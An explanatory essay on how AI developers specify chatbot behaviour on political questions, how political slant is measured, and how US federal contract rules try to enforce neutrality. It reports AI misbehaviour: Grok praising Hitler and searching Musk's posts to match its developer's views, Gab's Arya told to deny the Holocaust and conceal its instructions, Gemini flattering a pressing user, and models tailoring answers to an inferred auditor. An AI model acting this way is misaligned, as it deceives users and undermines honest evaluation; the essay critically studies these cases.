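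OpenAI and Anthropic differ on what a model should do when somebody asks for its opinion. In OpenAI's 2025 text, one compliant reply to the question about affirmative action starts "I don't have any opinions on that". Anthropic lets Claude decline to give its view while acknowledging that it has one. Whether a language model has opinions in any serious sense is disputed. A user may get contradictory accounts on this from two chatbots that are both behaving as their developers intended.

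xAI has published something different for Grok, namely system prompts. It began posting them in May 2025, after what it called an unauthorised change had made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A prompt published that July told Grok to look for sources representing all parties when a question involved subjective claims, and to assume that viewpoints taken from the media were biased. If a political question forced a particular format or a partisan response, Grok could ignore the restriction and pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint".

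OpenAI's text handles a similar case differently. A user says they will be punished unless the assistant picks a side in a debate, and in the approved answer the assistant flips an imaginary coin and says yes. A Grok that refused to choose and a GPT that chose at random would both be following their instructions.

Published prompts don't cover training and can be a poor guide to how a model will behave. In another line of the July prompt, xAI told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler on X. xAI deleted the line, apologised, and blamed other instructions that it had reactivated by mistake. Readers of the published prompt could see that the praise broke the rule because it was unsubstantiated, but they couldn't have predicted the praise from the rule.

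### Conflicts and gaps in written rules

The October 2025 Model Spec approves an answer to "Is the tooth fairy real?" that begins by saying some people believe in the tooth fairy and some don't. OpenAI defends this because the user may just be tinkering with the chatbot, or may be a parent with a child listening. That is sensible, but the question is factual and the tooth fairy does not exist, so the answer is also exactly the kind of false balance that the document forbids elsewhere. The example settles this conflict for the tooth fairy but gives no direct guidance on a question about horoscopes, which a parent might also ask in front of a child.

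OpenAI says its model should default to inaction if two root rules conflict. That would be a poor way to resolve a clash between honesty and kindness, because a chatbot that won't say whether the tooth fairy is real more or less reveals that she isn't. OpenAI tries to cover such cases with examples, but thezvi complains that many of the examples in the newest version have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult ones.

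In October 2025 Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked systematically for the difficult cases in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They started with about 3,300 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations and had language models write more than 300,000 requests that set one value against another. For example, a request for advice on charging different prices in richer and poorer regions sets business success against fairness. They put the requests to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and scored how strongly each answer favoured each of the two values. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

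Companies may want different things, so divergence between them does not prove that any one company's document is defective. A more telling test used five OpenAI models that were all supposed to follow the Model Spec. On the requests that divided models most, all five broke the Model Spec together 5 to 13 times as often as on other requests. The three AI judges that decided what counted as a breach agreed only moderately, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

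The low agreement may be the most important of these numbers. If three capable readers cannot agree whether an answer complies with a rule, the rule may be at fault, and neither OpenAI nor a complainant can then settle the dispute by citing it. But the researchers chose requests that force a painful choice between values such as fairness and profit, so the figures don't estimate how often the Model Spec fails to decide ordinary conversations, which include requests as simple as converting a recipe from ounces to grams.

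### Tendencies that no developer declared

A model can also follow every written rule that has been tested and still have leanings that its developer never described. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, looked for such leanings without asking about politics. They had models from several countries describe thousands of political figures and then rate how favourable their own descriptions were. Western and non-Western models differed in how favourably they described people involved in geopolitical conflicts. Western models also differed among themselves on matters such as inclusion and inequality, and the same model could rate a person differently in Chinese and in English.

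The title goes further than the evidence. A company's home country affects the text it collects, the people it hires to rate answers and the laws it must obey, and any of these could produce the pattern without anyone at the company wanting it. The difference between languages also suggests this, since a developer presumably doesn't have one ideology in English and another in Chinese. In judging a model, though, the cause matters less than the mismatch between what the developer promised and what the model does. If OpenAI promises an objective account and its model consistently describes one side's politicians more favourably, the model departs from that promise whether or not anyone intended it to.

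In July 2025, when users asked Grok 4 for its opinion on a divisive subject, it sometimes searched X for what Elon Musk, who controls xAI, had posted about it. Simon Willison reproduced this by asking for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The published prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk. xAI said that the model, which could identify xAI as its developer, looked up what the company or Musk might think in order to align itself with them. The company then added an instruction not to base answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

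If xAI's account is right, the model incorrectly inferred its developer's intention. An unscrupulous company could produce the same behaviour on purpose and give the same explanation. If there is a published rule against the behaviour, the next occurrence will at least be a breach of that rule.

### When the developer wants something bad

Gab's default chatbot, Arya, shows why a model's conformity to its developer's goal can't justify that goal. Gab instructed Arya to deny the Holocaust. By the standard of the developer's intention, Arya works properly when it tells a user that historians have exaggerated the genocide. According to a copy of the instructions that users extracted in April 2024, Gab also told Arya to be unbiased and impartial, and never to reveal those instructions.

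Publication would have usefully exposed Gab's goal to criticism, but it would not have made the goal acceptable. Anyone who judges a model therefore has to ask separately whether it does what its developer wanted and whether the developer was entitled to want that. A specification helps answer the first question, but OpenAI itself gives a reason to look beyond the developer for the second. It writes in *Collective alignment* (2025) that "no single person or institution" should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone.

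### Asking the public

OpenAI acted on that sentence by surveying over 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave. It found that they largely agreed with the Model Spec, and it made changes where they did not. In its September 2025 release notes, it attributed several improvements to the survey, along with clearer wording in the sections on prohibited content and on seeking the truth. The changes left the hierarchy in place, with OpenAI at the top, and OpenAI decided which disagreements to act on.

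In 2023, Anthropic had tried a bolder version with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. About 1,000 American adults contributed 1,127 statements on how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers kept the statements that had support across different groups of like-minded voters and turned them into a constitution. It overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution by roughly half, and put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people.

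They then trained one small model on each constitution, as Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI*. The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics tests and had similar political leanings. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias across nine social categories, such as age and disability. Neither model became a product, but in 2024 Anthropic added a principle on respect for disability rights to Claude 3's constitution and credited the exercise for it.

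Public consultation can reveal issues that a company's staff have missed, and disability seems to have been one. It helps less with divisive questions such as the minimum wage, where a neutral authority would be most useful, because the public's constitution keeps only widely supported statements. Participants can still agree on a procedure for such questions, such as presenting both sides. The support of 1,000 participants is a good reason for a company to adopt a rule, but however well they are chosen, they have no mandate to bind anyone else.

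### Rules made by the state

A government can set binding rules for companies, and China's has done so in detail. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require chatbots offered to the public in China to uphold "core socialist values". They prohibit content that incites people to subvert state power and require companies to take effective steps to improve accuracy.

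A technical standard of February 2024 turned this into tests. A company must prepare at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked. The company must also prepare at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those it is asked. The second set prevents a company from complying by making its chatbot avoid all political questions. These rules specify the tolerance that the Model Spec lacks, and they are drafted more precisely than anything OpenAI or Anthropic has published.

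The Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot became popular abroad in January 2025. Asked about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, it replied that the subject was beyond its current scope and suggested talking about something else. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec gives virtually the same reply as an example of a violation.

A legislature that answers to voters has a better claim than a company to set limits for everyone, and few people object when the law forbids a chatbot to help build a bomb. But seven government agencies issued China's measures, which protect the government from criticism, so the people who chose the restrictions were those with the most to gain from them. Any government that regulates how chatbots discuss politics has some version of this conflict of interest, including one that demands neutrality from its suppliers. This conflict is a reason to prefer laws that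 require disclosure to laws that prescribe answers.

OpenAI has committed not to let localisation override the stronger rules in ChatGPT "except as it relates to legal compliance". It has also committed to telling users when it significantly changes a model's behaviour because of local laws.

### A choice of models

The remaining candidate is the user, who chooses among products. Joanne Jang, who worked on model behaviour at OpenAI, accepted that no single set of standards could please everybody, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*. If so, developers could each state a different goal, and users could choose among them. OpenAI makes this easier for newcomers by dedicating the Model Spec to the public domain, so that a rival can copy it and change only the parts it dislikes.

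Grok is the main test of whether a large developer can deliberately offer a model with different politics. Musk had repeatedly promised to make it less liberal. In 2025 *The New York Times* put 41 political questions to successive versions and found that by July Grok's answers to more than half had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. On some social questions, they had moved to the left. xAI had moved Grok roughly in the direction Musk wanted, but with limited control.

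The market's justification is that users consent, so a person who knowingly picks a conservative chatbot has no grounds to complain when it gives a conservative answer. This holds only if the developer declares the leaning, the product has it, and the person chose the product. Employees generally use the chatbot their employer has bought, and pupils use their school's. Staying in a job or school doesn't mean they agreed to the chatbot's politics, so whoever signs the contract has to be able to defend the developer's goal to them.

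## Testing whether a model meets its standard

A public library buying a chatbot could require in the contract that the chatbot's default answers to political questions about values present both sides fairly. To check a product against that clause, someone has to choose the requests and settings, decide what to score and who will score it, and set how many failures are acceptable. Any of these choices can change whether the product passes. This is best documented for political slant, where different tests have ranked the same models in opposite orders.

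### Political compass tests

Early testers mostly borrowed questionnaires written for people. A popular choice was the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". It offers four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. It then places the respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found 12 papers that had given the quiz to language models. Ten of those papers used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers.

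When Röttger and colleagues offered ten models the same options without pressing them to choose, five models picked an option at most once, and even the most compliant did so for only about three-quarters of the propositions. They then read 100 of the answers that could not be scored. The model argued both sides in 63 of them and refused in only 6. The library would probably be happy with most of those 63 answers, but earlier researchers had written prompts to prevent such answers.

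Small changes of wording also changed GPT-3.5's answers. Asking it to "state" its opinion of a proposition, instead of asking how it "perceives" the proposition, moved its position by more than the distance between the quiz's 2020 placements of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Across ten such paraphrases, it contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions. When the researchers replaced the answer options with tasks such as writing a blog post, it went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 propositions, and never the other way.

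The quiz still gives some information about which way a model leans. GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, the two models in the paraphrase experiment, stayed in the left-libertarian quarter throughout. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the quiz because different questionnaires show models leaning the same way, and Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* also relies on it. But a model that leans left of the quiz's centre departs from neutrality only if that centre is neutral, and Stray and colleagues point out that nobody has argued that it is.

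### Choosing the requests

Röttger and colleagues recommended testing models on what people use them for, varying the wording, and limiting any conclusion to the settings tested. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*, applied this to writing assistance. They took 3,916 requests from real conversations, removed the subject and any slant from each, and combined them with 212 political issues, each worded neutrally, favourably and unfavourably. This produced 2,490,576 prompts. They ran about a quarter of these, collected five answers to each, and counted a model as having a default stance on an issue if at least half its answers to the neutral wording took the same position.

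GPT-4o-mini had a default stance on 180 of the 212 issues. The stance was neutral on 69 and clearly favourable or unfavourable on 111. Not all of those 111 are faults, because 25 of the issues in the collection are crimes or hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and white supremacy, and few people want a neutral essay on them. The library therefore has to list the issues its clause covers before it sees any results.

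AI companies' own tests use other kinds of request. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, each worded in five ways, from an angry liberal question to an angry conservative one, to check whether a model stays objective when the user does not. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests for the same kind of help on opposite sides, such as an essay arguing for each party's health policy. A model can do well by writing an equally good one-sided essay for whoever asks. This is a sensible test of equal treatment, but it reveals little about what the library's chatbot will do when a borrower simply asks about health policy.

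### The Washington Post's 30-word answers

In June 2026 *The Washington Post* put political questions to six models, and its journalists labelled each answer as containing only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reported that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides 93% of the time. Even Arya, which Gab promotes as conservative, leaned left more often than right.

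The published percentages fit a test of 30 questions per model. GPT-5.5's 80% would then be 24 answers out of 30. The formula for the Wilson interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed share, n is the number of questions and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.8 and n = 30, it runs from about 63% to 90%.

| Model | Only left-leaning arguments | 95% interval, if there were 30 questions |
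|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 63–90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 52–83% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% | 33–67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 27–61% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 25–58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 2–21% |

Chance cannot explain the gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but the test is too small to rank Arya, Claude and Grok. The true uncertainty is also larger than the intervals show, because they were calculated as if the questions were a random sample of all the political questions people might ask, when in fact journalists picked them.

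The newspaper had told the models to write no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, removed these conditions one after another. AI graders labelled the new answers, and one grader's labels matched the newspaper's own in 178 of 180 cases.

| Condition | GPT-5.5, left only | Claude Opus 4.8, left only |
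|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s published result | 80% | 43% |
| Replication without the word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Also without the other instructions | 34% | 9% |
| Also without fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

A thirty-word limit leaves little room for two arguments. The instructions also told the model not to give "the essay" a title, and the replication's author suspects that the word "essay" encouraged one-sided answers, though the evidence for this was within the margin of error. The word limit doesn't fully explain GPT-5.5's results, because Gemini fit in both sides under the same limit. The *Post*'s figures are useful to somebody who wants a chatbot for text messages, but they are a poor guide to the library's product, which will normally write several paragraphs.

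One of the fringe questions was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. The newspaper treated "yes" as the right-leaning answer, although the replication's author thinks most Republicans would reject it. Only Gemini offered an argument for conquest, and it got credit for balance, though another judge might have seen false balance. The replication kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. That cut-off seems reasonable, but choosing it still means deciding which views deserve consideration.

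### Deciding what to score

In the replication, AI graders also scored the answers to the remaining questions in other ways. GPT-5.5 gave no substantive right-leaning arguments in 21% of its answers, but showed at least some preference for the left in 73%. It therefore does fairly well if "a fair hearing" means that both sides appear, but badly if it means that the chatbot must not favour either. One reader of the replication imagined a model that always mentions both sides and then always recommends the left-wing policy. Such a model would get a perfect score for balance in the *Post*'s test.

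Averages can hide slant too. A chatbot that gave only left-leaning arguments on half the issues and only right-leaning ones on the rest would have an average slant of zero, even though every answer was one-sided. Averaging also assumes that every issue fits on one left-right scale, which Stray and colleagues found to be untrue. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues concluded in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) that tests with one axis are insufficient. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), Danish researchers used two axes, one for economics and one for freedom and authority, when they gave models questionnaires written for election candidates.

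A tester also has to decide how to count refusals. If the score is the share of left-leaning answers, a refusal looks neutral. OpenAI instead counts an unjustified political refusal as one of five kinds of bias. The other four are dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, and covering one side more fully. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a test that swaps the countries in questions about international conflicts, counts a refusal as unequal treatment only if the model refuses for one country and not the other.

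Meta reported in 2025 that its Llama 4 model refused less than 2% of requests on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. According to interest.co.nz, Meta also reported that the model refused unequally less than 1% of the time and showed a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3. In Anthropic's test, a version of Llama 4 refused 9% of requests, the highest rate of the six models. Both companies' figures may be right, since they sent different requests. In Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025), the researcher Jesse Dodge objected to advertising fewer refusals as progress, because some refusals make a model more usable. The library should count refusals separately and read a sample of them, since declining to name a favourite party is different from declining to explain a tax.

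### Human raters

The most direct way to find out whether people see a slant is to ask them. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put questions on 30 political topics to 24 models from eight companies. They then showed the answers, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans, who compared them in pairs and made 180,126 judgements (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025).

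*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. They saw about four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's. The average answers from Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Instructing the models to be neutral reduced the slant people saw.

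Democrats also perceived the slant, so these results are hard to dismiss as one party's grievance. But the raters judged how slanted the responses seemed, which can differ from how accurate they were or whether they treated each side equally. Surveys of this size are also too expensive to repeat for every new model, so companies mostly use AI graders.

### AI graders

OpenAI had GPT-5 grade its models' answers, and Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade its own models and four competitors'. Hall argues in *AI's Political Architecture* that companies should not grade their own models, and that AI graders often disagree with the public about slant.

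Anthropic's results show no obvious favouritism towards its own models. Its grader gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 97% for even-handedness and Grok 4 96%, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.1 (95%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%). GPT-5 got 89% and Llama 4 got 66%. When Anthropic used GPT-5 as a second grader, the two agreed on 92% of the pairs they both graded, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time.

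High agreement doesn't prove that either grader is right, because two models trained on similar text may share a bias. Sakhawat and colleagues found that models often label neutral news articles as left-leaning. A grader that does this would also rate a balanced answer as left-leaning. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), three AI judges and three human volunteers rated the same 100 answers from left to right. The correlation between their average scores was 0.626, so the AI scores accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the human ones. The researchers had chosen answers on which AI judges tended to disagree, which made this a hard test.

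Graders can also apply the same instructions differently. Anthropic's two graders, Claude and GPT-5, differed most on Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only said that the issue was complex and people disagreed. Claude failed such pairs because that answer didn't do what the user wanted. The library would probably want these pairs to fail too, but it should state that in the grading instructions.

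*Poli-Bias* is better designed than most. It used Claude as the judge and tested no Anthropic models. It then rescored everything with another company's model, checked whether hiding the countries' names changed the scores, and had two people grade 50 pairs without seeing the AI's scores.

### When the model guesses who is asking

A test can also influence the answers it is meant to measure. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ sharply. The models' answers were closer to Democrats' on 70–77% of the questions. That share fell to 14–43% when the researchers added a line in which the asker identified as a conservative Republican, and rose to 85–93% when the asker identified as a progressive Democrat.

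The researchers then had the models describe the person asking when the prompt gave no identity. In 94% of replies, the models described a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. In 75% of cases, they also described this person as wanting the answer Democrats prefer. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the usual left-wing score comes partly from answers tailored to please an imagined academic.

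The evidence that the asker's politics matter is strong. The evidence about the imagined academic is weaker, because it relies on the models' accounts of their own reasons, which may be wrong. Telling the models that the asker was a university researcher auditing AI changed little, which could mean either that they had already assumed this or that an auditor's presence made no difference.

OpenAI's evaluation seems to show the opposite, since angry liberal prompts made its models less objective than angry conservative ones did. But OpenAI scored how objective a written answer was, while Törnberg and Schimmel scored how far a multiple-choice answer moved. The models Törnberg and Schimmel tested started well to the left, so they had more room to move right. Both results give the library a reason to send each question in several voices, including a conservative's and a liberal's, and to avoid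 formats that only a pollster would use.

### Settings and languages

The library should test the finished product, with the system prompt its borrowers will get. Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with system prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini without them. It acknowledged that these prompts can noticeably change the results, so its ranking compares models tested under somewhat different conditions.

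If borrowers write in Spanish or Polish, the test has to include those languages. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) cites research in which a model's political orientation changed significantly with the language of the question. OpenAI tested mainly in American English and says early results suggest that the same kinds of bias appear in other regions, but the amount of bias could still differ. A fair summary of the American health care debate may also be useless to somebody asking about Poland's.

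Most of these tests also stop after one answer. Vetto, a company that designs evaluations for clients, instead ran conversations of 26 to 30 messages. Another model played a user with firm political views who kept pressing the tested model to agree. Four AI judges marked each conversation against up to 11 rules, such as keeping the same position under pressure and declining to endorse a side.

### Why Gemini and Grok change places

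| Test | What counted as good | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall and colleagues, late summer 2025 | Little perceived slant | Closest to neutral | Most left-slanted |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Equal help for opposite requests | 97% (2.5 Pro) | 96% (4) |
| Stray and colleagues, 2026 | Small gap in approval between the sides | 0.07 (3 Flash) | 0.01 (4.1) |
| *The Washington Post*, 2026 | Few answers with only left-leaning arguments | 7% (3.1 Pro) | 40% (4.3) |
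| Vetto | Rules kept in a long argument | 30% (3.1 Pro) | 72% (4.3) |

The results may differ partly because the studies tested different model versions. Grok had the smallest approval gap in Stray and colleagues' study but gave many more one-sided answers than Gemini in the *Post*'s test, which used later versions of both models. The comparison is therefore only suggestive. Grok's approval gap was also small partly because neither side liked its answers much.

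Vetto's result is harder to explain away, because Vetto tested practically the same models as the newspaper, Grok 4.3 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and ranked them in the opposite order. Vetto has a commercial interest in showing that simpler tests miss things, and it used AI to play the user and to judge the conversations. Still, its detailed scores may explain the difference. Gemini gave competing options similar coverage 85% of the time but held its position under pressure only 4% of the time. In one conversation, a nurse wanted Gemini to confirm that the economy had been better under Biden than under Trump. Gemini first explained that both sides could cite different figures, but several messages later it told the nurse, "You are absolutely right."

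Gemini can therefore be the most balanced model in a single short answer and the least steady in a long argument. A library whose borrowers mostly ask one question should give more weight to the *Post*'s kind of test, and a company that offers a chatbot as a daily companion should give more to Vetto's.

### Setting the tolerance

No model will be perfectly balanced every time, so the library has to decide how many failures it will accept, preferably before it sees any scores. OpenAI grades each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1. The reference answers it wrote to illustrate objectivity do not score zero, so a contract that required zero would rule them out. OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o scored as high as 0.138 and 0.107, and GPT-5 scored about 30% lower.

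The tolerance must also specify which set of answers the failure rate applies to. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias, but those answers include recipes and computer code. If one answer in 1,000 were about politics, 0.01% of all answers would equal 10% of the political ones.

Suppose the library requires both sides to appear in at least 90% of answers to the questions on its list. Gemini's 93% in the *Post*'s test (28 of 30 answers) would not show compliance, because the interval runs from 79% to 98%. The same 93% on 400 questions would give an interval from just over 90% to 95%. Asking the original 30 questions hundreds of times would show very precisely how the model answers those 30, but not how it answers the others.

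Some failures need a limit separate from the overall score. Grok had the best overall score in Vetto's test, but when a simulated user demanded one name for Brazil's 2026 presidential election, it answered "Flávio Bolsonaro". A library might tolerate uneven paragraphs in one answer in ten but refuse any product that tells borrowers how to vote.

### Repeating the test after an update

A pass applies only to the version the library tested. Google's, OpenAI's and xAI's models have all changed since Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's first survey, and a supplier can also change the system prompt without changing the model. The library should repeat the test after every update and keep a fixed set of questions so it can compare results.

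Testing each version of a model on the same questions makes small tests more informative. Suppose one version gives one-sided answers to 24 of 30 questions and the next does so for 18. If the testers used different questions each time, chance could explain the drop from 80% to 60%. If they used the same questions and only six answers changed, all from one-sided to balanced, chance is a less likely explanation. It would make all six change in the same direction only about 3% of the time, assuming that a change in either direction was equally likely. Testers should use the typical result of several attempts at each question, because sampling makes answers vary.

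The library also needs new questions that the supplier has not seen. OpenAI says it built its evaluation to "test and train" its models. Training on a test is a reasonable way to improve a product, but it makes the score weaker evidence of how the model handles other questions. If a new version scores 95% on the published questions and 70% on new ones of similar difficulty, training has probably fitted it to the published set.

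### Signs that a test measures something else

One way to check the test is to run deliberately bad chatbots through it. A program that answers every political question with "This is a complex issue and people disagree" gives no arguments for either side, so it would get a perfect score on a count of one-sided answers. If it passes, the test is rewarding models for saying nothing of substance. The opposite check is to submit answers that people on both sides have already called fair. If those fail, the grader or the scoring rule is probably at fault.

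Testers can also change wording in the prompt that ought not to affect the score. If the score moves a lot when they replace "essay" with "answer", it depends on the kind of writing the prompt seems to request. In Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study, the answers that people found more neutral tended to include words such as "balance" and "complex". To check whether raters are judging tone, testers could add such words to a one-sided answer without changing its arguments and see whether raters then call it neutral.

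As a last check after the purchase, library staff could read a random sample of real political conversations, with borrowers' permission, and score them by the same rule. If the chatbot was one-sided in 4% of the test answers but is one-sided in 20% of the conversations, the test questions were probably too different from what borrowers ask.

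## Writing the standard into an enforceable rule

Failing a test has no consequences until somebody writes them into a law, a regulation or a contract. US federal officials tried to do this between July 2025 and October 2026, writing at least seven versions of the idea that the government should buy only models whose answers are truthful and favour no ideology. The versions differ in the baseline they set, how far a model may depart from it, how officials can test a model, and what happens if it fails.

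### Executive Order 14319

President Trump signed the first version of such a rule, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on 23 July 2025. It lets federal agencies buy only large language models whose developers follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual and analytical requests truthfully, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and admit uncertainty when reliable information is missing or conflicting. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or they are "readily accessible to the end user".

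The order gives three examples of failures. One model, evidently Gemini, changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings. Another refused to make pictures celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. A third produced the answer that nobody should "misgender" a person, even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) presents the order as protection against ideologies that make outputs biased and less accurate. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes Trump as saying at the signing that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models".

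The order also gives a more careful justification, that the government should hesitate to regulate private companies' models but must not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. This distinction is sound because buyers can specify what they want, as the hospital group did with its pictures of doctors, and an agency that serves people of every party has a good reason to want a chatbot that favours none of them. But a supplier can meet the specification only if it is clear.

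The order is unclear because its two sentences on neutrality set different baselines. Suppose a supplier trains a chatbot to argue for a $15 minimum wage and prints a notice of this above every answer. The chatbot seems to breach the first sentence because it isn't neutral, but it complies with the second because any user can see the judgment. The order's instructions for implementation favour the second baseline, since they let vendors comply by disclosing a system prompt, a specification or test results. A model that leans left by accident isn't neutral either, but the second sentence doesn't cover it because that sentence applies only to intentional leanings.

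American conservatives complain about all three examples and about the only dogma the order names. From these, a supplier can learn which answers will cause trouble, but not what a neutral answer would contain. The order lists the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias among the faults of DEI. That list is in the statement of purpose and doesn't bind suppliers, but a cautious supplier might train its model to avoid the concept. The model would then do a poor job if a civil servant asked it to summarise research on unconscious bias.

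The order sets no tolerance and prescribes no test. However, if a vendor fails to correct a breach within a reasonable time and the agency ends the contract, the vendor must pay the cost of removing the system. Only the agency can use this remedy. A citizen who gets a slanted answer from a federal chatbot can't sue the government under the order.

### OMB's memorandum on documents

Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to carry out the order. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), and officials usually call the memorandum M-26-04. It repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Since 11 December 2025, agencies have had to ask every vendor of a language model for at least four things:

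- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, known risks and test scores
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

An agency can ask for more if the intended use calls for it, as a chatbot for the public might. It can request the system prompt, particularly any instructions on questions where information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. It can also request the results of tests using paired political prompts, and a list of changes the vendor made to comply with any other government's rules, which would include Colorado's. Agencies should normally not ask for model weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

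The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that the memorandum doesn't prohibit any particular model and only requires information about how vendors build, train and modify their products. That requirement is easy to enforce because an official can check whether a document has arrived, but deciding whether the document shows compliance is much harder. For example, the memorandum sets no pass mark for an official to apply to a vendor's even-handedness score.

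Under the memorandum, the baseline should depend on the use. In its example of a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality. An agency should be able to terminate the contract when a vendor refuses to correct an identified breach, which is a narrower remedy than the word "woke" in the order's title might suggest. The memorandum expires two years after its issue unless OMB decides otherwise.

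### The Energy Department's clause

The fullest version is the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (May 2026), which gave the department's purchasing officers a complete contract clause. Under the clause, unless a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective, the system's default answers must not promote or disadvantage "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". The clause therefore covers the model's default behaviour regardless of what its developer intended, and it settles one ambiguity in the order. A chatbot that argued for a $15 minimum wage would be in breach even with a printed notice.

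But the baseline is too broad. If someone asks the department's chatbot whether burning coal warms the climate, the accurate answer is yes, which disadvantages the viewpoint that it doesn't. The clause also requires factual accuracy, but it doesn't specify which duty prevails.

Contractors must test for bias with pairs of prompts and with ambiguous questions where feasible, and must normally verify every year that the system still complies. The clause is unclear about who writes the tests, which it calls "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites". It forbids "systematic" favouritism and requires contractors to correct "material instances" of bias, but sets no numerical threshold for either. The department tells its officers to set minimum thresholds for accuracy in each purchase, so it could have asked for a neutrality threshold too.

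The department's first remedy is to send a written notice and give the contractor time to correct the problem without charge. If that fails, the department can withhold payment for the affected work, suspend particular functions, record the failure for use in later contract decisions, or terminate the contract. The contractor must also give notice before any change that is reasonably likely to affect neutrality, which leaves time for a new test.

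### Three versions from the General Services Administration

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for much of the federal government. On 6 March 2026, it issued the first draft of a contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). The draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to follow the two principles. GSA named DEI again and left out the order's exception for judgments that users prompt or can readily see. Read strictly, the ban might have applied even when an official asked for the strongest partisan case against a proposed rule.

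GSA also reserved the right to test systems with its own benchmarks, including for "unsolicited ideological content", and had no duty to disclose the questions or the methods. Some secrecy about the questions is reasonable, since suppliers could train on them, but keeping the scoring rule secret is much harder to defend. GSA could withhold the questions and still publish what the tests cover and the score needed to pass.

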